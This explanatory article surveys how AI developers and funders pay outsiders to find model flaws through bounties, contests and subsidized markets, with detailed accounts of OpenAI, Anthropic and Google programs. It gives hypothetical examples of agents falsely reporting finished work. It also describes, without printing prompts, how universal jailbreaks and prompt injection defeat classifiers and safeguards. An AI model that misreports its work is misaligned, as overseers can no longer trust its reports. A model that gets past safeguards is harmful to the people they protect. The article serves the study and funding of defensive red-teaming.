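# Bounties, contests and subsidized markets for finding flaws in AI models

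## What outsiders are paid to find, and the three ways of paying them

AI companies, governments and charitable funders pay people outside the companies to search AI models for flaws. A flaw here means any behavior that the model's developer did not intend or says it prevents, such as a chatbot answering a question it should refuse or a coding assistant claiming to have run a test it never ran. The sponsor provides the money, and a finder is an outsider who searches in the hope of payment or credit. The sponsor can post a price for every flaw reported (a bounty), hold a competition with fixed prizes and a deadline (a contest), or put money into a market where finders profit from what they know (a subsidized market).

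Most of these models are large language models, which learn to generate text by training on enormous amounts of it. Many now also work as agents, browsing websites, editing files and running programs for users.

### Why a developer cannot read off a model's flaws

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. If it leaks a password, an engineer can trace the leak to a particular line. A language model has very little code of this kind. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and an engineer can't tell from reading them when the model will refuse a request and when it will comply. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a 2024 policy brief, Rehse, Valet and Walter conclude that evaluators therefore have to study a model's behavior by giving it inputs and examining the outputs.

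Testers can only try a sample of the possible inputs, because a model accepts any string of letters, digits and symbols. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word messages, and real conversations run to thousands of words. Rehse and colleagues accept that nobody can completely rule out unwanted behavior, and they propose measuring how much effort it takes to produce it. Test results can also become outdated, since a developer who adapts a model to a new use may add or remove capabilities without noticing.

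Large developers pay outsiders to find flaws in their models even though they also employ red teams for this work. A red team attacks its own organization's systems as a real attacker would, to find the weak points first. Its members know the system from inside and can often test it before release.

One reason to pay outsiders is the variety of what they know. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, argues that developers cannot identify all the critical flaws in their systems, particularly once customers use them in settings the developers did not anticipate. Outsiders bring knowledge of those settings, so a pharmacist, for example, will think of questions that would not occur to a security engineer.

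The other reason is independence. Staff testers examine their employer's product and, as Rehse and colleagues point out, often grade their own success too. Inviting outside experts only partly solves this, because the developer picks them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 evaluation of open release, warns that letting the developer choose can lead to capture of the whole exercise and narrow the range of concerns. An open offer lets finders select themselves, but nobody has vetted them.

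Outsiders add to the red team's work but do not replace it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes outside researchers as assisting in-house teams, mostly by testing models after their public release, which is late to find a flaw. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), Avin, Belfield and colleagues favor bounties but also insist that developers put more resources into finding flaws before release.

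### Jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and misbehavior

Sponsors buy three different things under the name of flaws, and the cost of checking a finder's claim differs a good deal among them.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Suppose a developer tells an AI homework tutor never to complete certain kinds of assignments for pupils, including essays. A prompt that gets the tutor to write a pupil's essay is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable prompt or method that gets the tutor to complete every forbidden kind of assignment.

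Jailbreaks are usually the easiest of the three to verify, because the sponsor can enter the same input and read the answer. But models respond with some randomness, so an input that works once may fail the next time, and a program has to set a required success rate. For prompt injection, a related flaw in which text planted by a third party takes over somebody's agent, OpenAI (2026) requires success in at least half of all attempts. The checker must also decide whether the answer broke a rule. Rehse and colleagues note that an invented event is acceptable in fiction but a failure in political news. Checking a claim that a jailbreak is universal takes longer still, because someone has to put the whole set of forbidden questions to the model and grade each reply.

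A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would enable serious harm, whether or not safeguards normally block it. For example, a model might be able to talk most of a group of volunteers into changing their choice of dessert. That is harmless, but the same skill would help a swindler. There is no answer key for checking a claim that a model has such a capability. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, explains that benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, measure harms that people already understand. When a model shows a new ability, such as persuasion, the team has to define the harm and build new tests for it. Testing the dessert claim would require volunteers, a comparison group and some agreement on how much persuasion is too much. Fully demonstrating a more serious capability may itself cause harm. *AI Safety Bounties*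 (2023), a report from the research organization Rethink Priorities, compares this problem to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

Misbehavior is harmful or deceptive conduct by the model itself, without a user asking for it. For example, an agent told to sort 1,000 photographs might sort 600 and report that it has finished. Anyone can confirm that the report is false by counting the photographs, but it is much harder to establish whether the report was deceptive or a counting error, whether the finder's instructions encouraged it, and whether the same thing would happen in ordinary use. The checker needs the full record of the session and several fresh runs, and has to remember that the finder had a financial reason to set up conditions in which the model would fail.

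### Scope, triage and duplicates

The scope of a program is the list of models, behaviors and methods for which it will pay. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability program. OpenAI's 2026 program pays for certain harmful actions by agents but not, for example, for jailbreaks that only produce rude language. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that the scope was often ambiguous even after a careful reading of the rules.

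Someone has to triage each report, which means checking whether it is valid, new and serious. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the exact model and version, how the finder reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location, because laws differ. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems. A long form speeds up triage but discourages people from reporting.

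Triage also takes people. Kenway, François and colleagues observe in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* that an organization needs the internal capacity to prioritize reports and act on them before a bounty can do much good. Rehse and colleagues would pay separate validators whose expertise matches the model's use, such as physicians or medical scientists for a medical model.

A duplicate is a report of a flaw that someone else has already reported. Software bounties generally pay nothing for duplicates, according to a design guide that *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) applies to programs that reward evidence of unfair bias. Two software reports describe the same bug if they lead to the same faulty line of code, but a model has no such line to compare. Two inputs with no words in common may succeed for the same reason, and a sponsor who calls the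 later one a duplicate is making a judgment the finder usually cannot check.

### From software bugs to model behavior

In 1983 a Silicon Valley startup, Hunter & Ready, offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who could find a bug in its operating system, according to *Bounties Mount for Bugs* in Communications of the ACM. On October 10, 1995, according to a University of Fribourg timeline, Netscape began rewarding users who found bugs in test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Middlemen also began paying for flaws. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* analyzes the business of one of them, iDefense, which paid finders for each flaw and passed the information to its clients. From 2012 the platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd received and sorted reports for companies that did not want to do so themselves. The US Department of Defense used HackerOne in 2016 for a program called Hack the Pentagon.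 HackerOne paid out $7 million that year and $12 million in 2017.

The idea of bounties reached AI through *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether existing bounties would come to cover AI, whether AI vendors should offer their own, and whether governments or charities could pay where vendors would not. In the same appendix they asked what the equivalent of "patching" is for an AI system, which has proved the hardest of these questions to answer.

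*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems, because outsiders had too little incentive to look for them and no formal way to report them. It also cautioned that the analogy with software is imperfect and that the community of finders might be too small to give strong assurance. Avin and colleagues took up the proposal in the journal *Science* in 2021. That year, Twitter offered $7,000 in prizes for evidence of harm from its image-cropping algorithm and gave entrants one week.

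OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. Rethink Priorities reports one researcher's view that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, mainly because of mistakes in how the contest was set up. This is a single opinion, and OpenAI has not released the entries, but it is a useful warning against judging a program by the number of entries it receives.

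In April 2023 OpenAI (2023) opened a standing bounty through Bugcrowd, with rewards of $200 to $20,000 for conventional security holes. SC Media, a security news outlet, reported that the rules excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI explained on the program page, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

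This was a fair description of models but a weaker argument against paying for jailbreaks, because information can be worth buying before anyone knows how to act on it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had argued three years earlier that a sponsor might pay for a flaw with no ready fix so that users at least have accurate documentation. Rethink Priorities adds that a single report will rarely make a model safer, but many reports can show a developer which kinds of attack are common. The better argument for excluding jailbreaks is probably triage. SC Media cites Bugcrowd data showing that about 75% of submissions to the new program were accepted or rejected within three hours, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have kept up that pace if it had also received a large number of jailbreaks.

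Companies have since adopted different policies on jailbreaks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, listed Anthropic as paying up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak and Google as excluding jailbreaks. OpenAI's 2026 program still leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns.

### Three payment rules

A program's name is a poor guide to how it pays, so it is safer to classify programs by the rule that determines when they pay. Kucenko and colleagues found five "bias bounties", all of which were time-limited contests. *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006) likewise describes "vulnerability markets" as a term for a broad range of concepts that people easily confuse.

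A bounty is a standing offer to pay a stated price for each valid flaw reported. A contest is a time-limited competition that divides a fixed prize pool by rank or by order of success. In a subsidized market, a sponsor funds trading in flaws, or in claims about flaws, so that finders can profit from what they discover.

| | Bounty | Contest | Subsidized market |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | A valid, new report within scope | A winning rank, or succeeding before others | A sale at the market's price, or a claim that proves correct |
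| Who bears the risk of finding nothing | The finder, who loses time | The finder, who may also find a flaw and win nothing; with guaranteed prizes, the sponsor too | The finder, who in a market in claims may also lose a stake |
| Is total spending capped? | No, unless the sponsor adds a budget | Yes, at the prize pool | Usually, at the subsidy |
| When the sponsor learns of a flaw | When a finder reports it | Often near the deadline; sooner if the first success wins | At the sale; in a market in claims, a price move may give a hint before any details |

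Suppose a sponsor has $100,000. If it offers a bounty of $5,000 per flaw, it can pay for 20. If finders report 60, the sponsor owes $300,000 or has to close the program early, and if they report none, it keeps all the money. In a contest with guaranteed prizes for the best entries, the sponsor pays $100,000 whether finders report 60 flaws or 3.

In a subsidized market, finders earn money by trading on what they have found. *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software* (2018) proposes futures contracts on questions such as whether someone will find a vulnerability or fix a bug. Applied to a model, a contract might pay $1 if anybody demonstrates a universal jailbreak by June 30, and nothing otherwise. The contract is cheap while most traders think this unlikely. A finder who already has such a jailbreak could buy 10,000 contracts at an average of 40 cents, spending $4,000, then demonstrate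 the jailbreak and collect $10,000. The sponsor funds the other side of the trade because the finder might otherwise have nobody to buy from.

Rehse and colleagues propose a market in the flaws themselves. A developer commissions an independent organizer, finders submit inputs, validators judge the results, and the reward rises with the harm and novelty a finder demonstrates. This resembles a bounty with a variable price, and real programs also mix methods of payment. Twitter's contest paid by rank but set aside separate prizes for the most innovative and the most generalizable entries. One design that Rethink Priorities recommends has no closing date, but a panel of experts chooses which discoveries deserve money, as in a contest.

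Five questions divide the supporters of the three designs:

- Who takes part? A large prize may attract specialists, or it may attract only those who can afford months of unpaid searching.
- How much work do finders duplicate? When only the first report earns money, many people may search the same ground while other parts of the model get no attention.
- When do the developer and the public hear of a finding? A finder with a contest entry or a market position may gain by waiting. Coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay, depends on terms that both sides will accept.
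- Who can game the rules? Finders can split one flaw into several reports, insiders can pass on or trade on what they know, and sponsors can reject valid claims to save money.
- What does an unclaimed prize show? The model may be robust. It is also possible that the prize was too small for anyone capable of winning it to try.

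## The case for standing bounties

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model can post it online, sell it, use it or forget about it. A standing bounty also lets them report it for a payment they can look up beforehand, and the offer is open whenever they find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) gives the usual cybersecurity argument that hackers who can earn money by reporting a flaw have less reason to exploit it.

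Bounties for chatbot flaws often compete with publicity. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many people already look for safety flaws and share them on Twitter for fun. To win these people over, a sponsor only has to offer something they value more than the satisfaction of posting a screenshot. Finders who would sell to criminals are harder to win over. Alex Rice, chief technology officer of HackerOne, told Rethink Priorities that if a model has a dangerous use, well-resourced people with bad intentions will find it anyway, so a bounty mainly improves the odds that someone well-intentioned finds it first. This argument is convincing only if the developer can act on the warning, for instance by blocking the method or withdrawing the model.

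Supporters also like that bounties pay only for results. A sponsor pays salaried testers even when they find nothing, but outsiders who find nothing take up only the time needed to reject their bad reports. The sponsor can therefore invite people who seem unlikely to succeed, and some of them will do well. In a 2013 study of Google's Chrome bounty, cited by Rethink Priorities, Finifter and colleagues counted 31 awards for bugs that Chrome's team considered clever or novel.

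A sponsor can also pay more for the flaws that would do the most damage. Google pays more for an AI flaw in Search than for one in NotebookLM, its research assistant. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards for conventional security holes. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that medium, high and critical findings now earn, on average, over four times as much as before, measured at the middle of each range. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one earns up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, which depend partly on the quality of the report and the finder's loyalty tier.

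A finder who expects bounties to rise may delay reporting a flaw until they do. OpenAI applied its new bounty ranges to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, which reduces the incentive to wait. It also promised separate bonus pools for short campaigns on newly launched features.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI has a separate, private program for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. It opened the program in July 2025 with ten questions and a single product, ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). The following month it applied the same format to GPT-5 (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025), and it later reduced the questions to five for GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). On July 9, 2026, it made the program continuous and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026).

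| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Continuing program (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward; GPT-5.5 until July 27 |
| Test | One prompt that gets answers to ten questions | One prompt that gets answers to five questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge |
| Top reward | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
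| Lesser rewards | $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from people with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and OpenAI also approached testers it already trusted. Those it accepted signed a confidentiality agreement and joined a dedicated platform. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, finders had to start with a clean chat, so that earlier messages could not prepare the model, and get every answer without triggering OpenAI's moderation.

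The GPT-5 round was effectively a contest, since it had a closing date for applications and offered $25,000 for only the first success. The July 2026 announcement has no closing date and does not reserve the reward for the first finder, which makes the program much closer to a true bounty. People who join late could therefore still earn a reward after someone else has succeeded.

The higher reward also raises a finder's expected pay. Someone who expects to spend 100 hours for a 5% chance of success can expect $12.50 an hour from a $25,000 reward and $25 an hour from a $50,000 one. But a finder who gets answers to four questions out of five still can't predict the payment, because OpenAI decides the smaller awards case by case.

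### OpenAI's public safety bounty

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public on Bugcrowd. It covers harm that does not involve a conventional security hole, mainly harm by agents. OpenAI will pay for reports showing, for example, that an attacker's text can make somebody's agent leak private information, or that an agent can carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. The bounty also covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, ways around account bans, and connections made through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to services such as email and databases.

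Two OpenAI teams, one for safety and one for security, triage the reports and can pass them to each other. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a finder has to show a severe problem that occurs consistently and recommend clear steps to address it. OpenAI has the final say on whether to pay and how much.

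TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that in 2023 OpenAI asked people to send model safety issues through a separate form because investigating them took so much specialist research. The 2026 program pays for some of these issues but still favors fixable flaws. Outside the listed categories, OpenAI will consider a report if it shows a direct path to user harm and comes with "actionable, discrete remediation steps." A finder can propose such steps much more easily for a badly chosen permission setting than for a model's tendency to lie.

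### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic began paying up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. Axios reported that no technology company at the time had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's outputs. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a higher maximum of $25,000 and early access to unreleased safeguards for participants. Anthropic said it kept the program invite-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. When the round ended in May 2025, its participants moved to a new program testing the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

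These safeguards are classifiers, additional models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has paid people to attack them. Participants receive eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and look for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them. The reward rises with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum that has varied between $25,000 and $35,000.

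Anthropic changed several terms along the way. At first it gave finders credits to spend on using the model, but it later switched to direct free access, which was easier for finders and harder to misuse. It also replaced four of the eight questions and released the old ones with their grading rubrics. Cunningham and colleagues found that sharing test questions and rubrics improved the submissions. Sharing them should also reduce finders' risk, since people who can grade their own work are less likely to spend weeks on something Anthropic will reject.

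Anthropic also raised the maximum payment to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for methods that worked on fewer questions, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. These changes concentrate effort on the most dangerous discoveries. But someone whose method works on three questions now has less reason to report it, even though a criminal might need the answer to only one.

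Before releasing its model Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bounty that took over 1,000 hours, SecurityWeek reported. The company has since opened its newest program on HackerOne, where security researchers can submit jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks.

Google's program pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws but excludes jailbreaks. The highest rewards are for flaws that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak a user's sensitive data. Google also pays for ways to steal model parameters and for attacks in which one user manipulates another user's assistant. A possible defense of this policy is that a jailbreak's output reaches only the person who asked for it, whereas these attacks have an innocent victim. That defense works for rude language but not for instructions that would help somebody build a weapon. The forum post argues that Google should probably pay for jailbreaks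 that produce dangerous information.

When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, many offered even less. Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, and the institute found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Someone who found a jailbreak in those companies' models had no official buyer for it as an alternative to publishing it.

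### Few awards and small payments

OpenAI's public program had rewarded only six reports when *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared in June 2026. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. But too few people may know about the program, or OpenAI may interpret the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects, or why.

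The numbers are not as bad as they look. The post dates the program to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six awards probably represent about three months of public operation instead of eleven. Within days of the launch, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported two awards averaging $500. It also reported that OpenAI's older security program had rewarded 417 bugs, with a recent average of $590.95 and a maximum of $100,000, so a low average doesn't prove that a sponsor is stingy. Still, the six awards averaged the program's minimum, which means that none exceeded it. Either finders reported nothing serious, or OpenAI did not rate what they reported as serious.

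The post also objects to a rule that a flaw must be reproducible at least 50% of the time, but OpenAI's announcement applies that figure only to prompt injection. The program's rules, which the post quotes, accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the finder can show that the result was not a fluke.

OpenAI has a practical reason to want attacks that work reliably, since they take fewer attempts to verify. If an attack works half the time, a checker who makes five attempts has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed. If it works one time in a hundred, the checker needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. But an attack with a low success rate can still do a lot of harm when an attacker can easily make many attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time and reaches 10,000 agents will take over about 100 of them. According to the post, terrorists would need only one successful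 jailbreak. A sponsor could deal with both concerns by asking finders for records of all their attempts and basing the reward on both the success rate and the likely harm.

OpenAI could reasonably withhold the details of rejected reports, because a rejected report may still describe a method that works, and publishing it would help attackers. This concern does not apply to totals, so OpenAI could still say how many reports it received, how many it rejected on each ground and how long it took to decide. The post also asks for examples of eligible and ineligible flaws, with explanations, so that finders waste less time.

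The post criticized OpenAI's biology bounty for lasting only about three months, but OpenAI made it continuous a few weeks later. Entry is still restricted. The post recommends giving people without a track record a way to enter, perhaps through a test environment that contains nothing sensitive, where a language model could grade their attempts. It also urges developers to study whether their bounties help, since the effect may be negligible.

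### Why universal jailbreaks are easier to price

A universal jailbreak suits a bounty because the sponsor can set the test in advance. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Anthropic first puts each question to a model without safeguards. Language models turn that model's answers into a rubric of key information, then grade the finder's answers against it. An answer counts if it scores at least half as well as the unguarded model's answer.

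Anthropic grades the detail because a jailbreak can damage the model's abilities. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A finder who showed only that the model had stopped refusing might have obtained mostly nonsense.

This test's 50% line is arbitrary, and an answer can score well by repeating the unguarded model's mistakes. But both sides know the standard before the finder starts work, which makes the offer of $35,000 believable.

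Without an agreed test, a finder and a company can disagree about the same evidence. SecurityWeek reported that a finder known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and said they had obtained useful information on sensitive topics from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. If both sides had agreed on a set of questions beforehand, they could have settled most of the argument by testing the method on those questions.

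Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026). The draft considers how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, how easily attackers could weaponize it and how easily others could discover it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the draft treats a technique as severe only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, makes an attack much cheaper or quicker, or greatly reduces the skill it requires. If a sponsor based its payments on this scale, a jailbreak would lose value whenever public tools improved, and finders would have to guess what their work would be worth when they finished.

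Bounties for misbehavior are harder still, because the sponsor often doesn't know what the model will do wrong. With a jailbreak, the sponsor knows which answers the model should withhold and pays finders for a way to get them. Suppose a sponsor offers $10,000 for proof that an agent lies about finishing its work. As with the photo-sorting agent, somebody has to separate lies from honest mistakes and from behavior that the finder provoked. Unless the sponsor settles these distinctions in advance, the finder's payment depends on somebody's opinion. But settling all of them means writing a test that the sponsor's own staff can run.

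OpenAI's public program partly avoids the problem by paying for reports that show harm. An agent's action can qualify if the finder shows "plausible and material harm," and nobody has to establish why the agent did it. The rule is workable, but it gives finders little reason to report an agent's lies about trivial things, and those lies may be the best early warning that it will lie about important ones.

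Some misbehavior, such as inventing facts, is also so common that a sponsor who paid $1,000 for each case would soon run out of money. Rethink Priorities lists deception, flattery, invented facts and the use of loopholes to complete a task among possible targets, but warns that some of them occur too often to justify high prizes unless the developer has specifically designed the model to avoid them.

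Adam Gleave, the head of the research organization FAR AI, suggested a compromise to Rethink Priorities. A finder proposes an issue and a way to demonstrate it, for example that a model flatters people to different degrees depending on their apparent gender. If the organizer thinks the demonstration would be valuable, it names a price before the finder does the work. Both sides have then agreed on a test for that case. But the organizer needs experts to review every proposal, and the finder has to reveal a promising idea before anyone has committed to pay for it.

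### Standards set by an outside organization

In the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google programs, the developer sets the rules, judges the reports and decides the payments. Rethink Priorities, whose report dates from the first half of 2023, would prefer an independent organization or a government to set the standard. The example it gives is ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR. Its proposal works like this:

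1. The evaluator tests a model for dangerous capabilities and establishes which ones it can demonstrate.
2. It publishes precise descriptions of capabilities that would go beyond those findings and attaches a prize to each, from $1,000 to $1 million.
3. Members of the public try to make generally available models show these capabilities.
4. The evaluator pays for successful demonstrations and, by default, publishes every submission that is safe to publish.

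Smaller prizes would go to people who demonstrate capabilities that the evaluator already knows about but that are hard to bring out. The evaluator would learn little about the model from these demonstrations, but would learn who has a talent for the work.

Rethink Priorities estimates that a trial would cost about $500,000 in prizes and take four months of staff time, one for choosing the criteria and three for publicity and administration. It expects nobody to win a top prize. The $1 million figure is a rough guess. Rethink Priorities started with someone else's suggestion of $10 million for a trial prize in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and divided it by ten because it considers the demonstrations less valuable.

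The main argument for precise standards is that they attract better finders. Organizers of other AI prizes told Rethink Priorities that talented people will spend serious time on a problem if they know exactly what wins, and that established researchers are less willing to trust a panel's judgment. The argument for independence is that developers will tend to spend too little on finding dangerous capabilities, because most of the benefit of exposing them goes to other people. One person Rethink Priorities consulted argued that companies already have enough reason to prevent misuse of their models. Rethink Priorities responds that commercial pressure will produce some effort, but less than society needs.

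An outside organizer would still depend on the developer's cooperation, because a developer that sees suspicious activity may ban the finder's account. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends a safe harbor, a promise not to penalize people for testing within the rules. It would approach developers first and proceed without them only if they refused for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns.

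The more serious objection is that a finder might cause the harm to prove that it is possible. Professional evaluators test dangerous capabilities in a closed virtual environment, but a member of the public might try a phishing scam on real people to win a large prize for showing that a model can run one. Rethink Priorities was unsure whether bounties would remain beneficial as models became more capable, and recommended reviewing the danger every year and stopping if it became too great. There is more reason for this doubt now than in 2023. According to the forum post, Anthropic delayed the public release of its Claude Mythos model because of internal test results on its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

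For unreleased models, Rethink Priorities proposes inviting about 20 vetted finders to work on a developer's private systems for a week, with prizes of up to $100,000 and a total cost of around $260,000. This would let the developer supervise the experiments much more closely. But a one-week event for 20 people would not cover someone who finds something dangerous a month later.

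## The case for contests

A contest gives up that year-round coverage to set a deadline for finders who would otherwise put the work off. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that runs public contests with AI developers and governments, often adds new tasks every week during a contest, which brings people back and gives latecomers a chance. A deadline also helps the sponsor, who can hire judges for one month and keep them busy throughout.

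A contest also fixes the sponsor's prize costs in advance. In a Gray Swan contest in spring 2025, finders got AI agents to break their rules about 62,000 times. At $250 per success, the minimum in OpenAI's public bounty, the sponsors would have owed about $15.5 million before removing duplicates. The prize pool was $171,800, or $2.76 per success. Few of those successes would have earned $250 from a bounty, so the sponsors did not save $15 million. But a developer whose model breaks easily can afford a contest even when a bounty might be too expensive. Someone still has to pay for the judges and for access to the models, and the prize pool does not cap those costs.

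Supporters care at least as much about measurement. A bounty report usually concerns one model, and the developer may see only the attempt that worked. Contest organizers can have the same people attack many models under the same rules, and they can also record the failed attempts. Those records matter because a model that breaks ten times in 20 attempts is much easier to break than one that breaks ten times in 20,000. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's center for AI standards, adds that human attackers adapt to the model and defenses they face, while a fixed set of tests becomes outdated. It also suggests that the differences between models can help customers choose one.

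### How much effort a prize buys

The simplest economic model of a contest comes from Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980 in a paper on lobbying. Equal entrants, n of them, compete for a prize V. Each decides how much time and money to spend, and an entrant's chance of winning is their share of what everybody spends. Someone who spends x while the others spend X between them can expect to make

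V · x / (x + X) − x

It pays to spend more until the last dollar brings in only one dollar of expected prize money, which happens when V · X / (x + X)² = 1. Identical entrants all spend the same amount, so X = (n − 1)x, and substituting this gives

x = V(n − 1) / n²

With a prize of $100,000 and two entrants, each spends $25,000 for an even chance of winning. An entrant who spent $30,000 instead would have about a 55% chance, but the extra $5,000 would add only about $4,500 in expected winnings. With 50 entrants, each spends $1,960 and the total is $98,000. A larger field therefore leads each finder to do less work but gives the sponsor more work overall, up to the value of the prize. Each of the 50 finders gains little, expecting $2,000 in prize money for $1,960 of work.

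Real finders differ in skill, which can reduce the amount of useful work they do. If one of two finders needs three times as long to do the same work, the model predicts that each will spend $18,750, because the weaker finder is unlikely to win and the stronger one faces less competition. The amount of useful work falls by half. The model also assumes a particular mix of luck and effort. If a lucky guess wins as often as a month's work, finders have little reason to work for a month.

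The model also leaves out fame. Gray Swan offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten best finders in its 2025 contest, and someone who wants the job may spend far more time than the prize money justifies.

A sponsor looking for a universal jailbreak needs only one person to succeed, and near misses may be worth very little, so total effort may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose each finder independently has a 2% chance of a rare discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds is 4% with two finders and 64% with 50. Even if the larger field discouraged people enough to cut each one's chance to 1%, the chance with 50 would still be 39%.

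Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found the same two effects in 9,661 software contests (*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, 2011). Extra competitors reduced everyone's effort, but the best result still improved on the most uncertain problems. Finding a new kind of flaw in a model is probably closer to those problems than to routine programming. But finders who have all read the same advice on jailbreaking are not searching independently, so 50 of them may offer much less than 50 separate chances of finding a flaw.

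### Whether to announce a success

An organizer who receives a winning entry on the tenth day of a 30-day contest can announce it or keep it secret. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) analyzes this choice. In its model, nobody knows at the start whether success is possible, and entrants lose confidence as they fail. The search for a universal jailbreak, as in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, fits this model quite well.

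An organizer who gives the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed does best to announce that success at once, and an organizer who announces every success does best to give the whole prize to the first. But changing both rules together can produce more innovation. Under certain conditions, the best contest hides all successes until the deadline and then divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeded.

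For example, ten teams might compete for $100,000, each thinking there is a 50% chance that the model can be broken at all. If it can, each team has a 2% chance of breaking it each day. A day's work costs $100.

When a contest has a single winner and announces the win publicly, the lack of an announcement is evidence that the model can't be broken. After 15 days without a winner, every team knows that ten teams have failed for 15 days each. Each team should then put the chance that the model is breakable at about 5%, so another day's work is no longer worth $100, and they all stop.

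When the organizer hides successes and splits the prize, a team knows only about its own failures. After 15 days, it still thinks there is a 42% chance that the model is breakable. It would share the prize with any teams that have already succeeded, and its expected share is about $22,000. Another day's work is worth roughly $190. In this example, every team that has not yet succeeded keeps working until the end of the month.

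If the model is breakable, the public contest has about a 95% chance of revealing the flaw, and the extra work in the hidden contest only raises that chance to more than 99%. The gain would be larger if teams started out more pessimistic or if success were rarer. The organizer of a hidden contest would also have to keep the developer from fixing the flaw before the deadline, since a change in the model's behavior would reveal that it had been found.

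Halac, Kartik and Liu assume that the sponsor wants one success. A sponsor who wants many different flaws has to reward more than the first one found. Discouragement is also less of a problem when everybody expects the models to fail, as in most of Gray Swan's contests.

### Gray Swan's agent challenge

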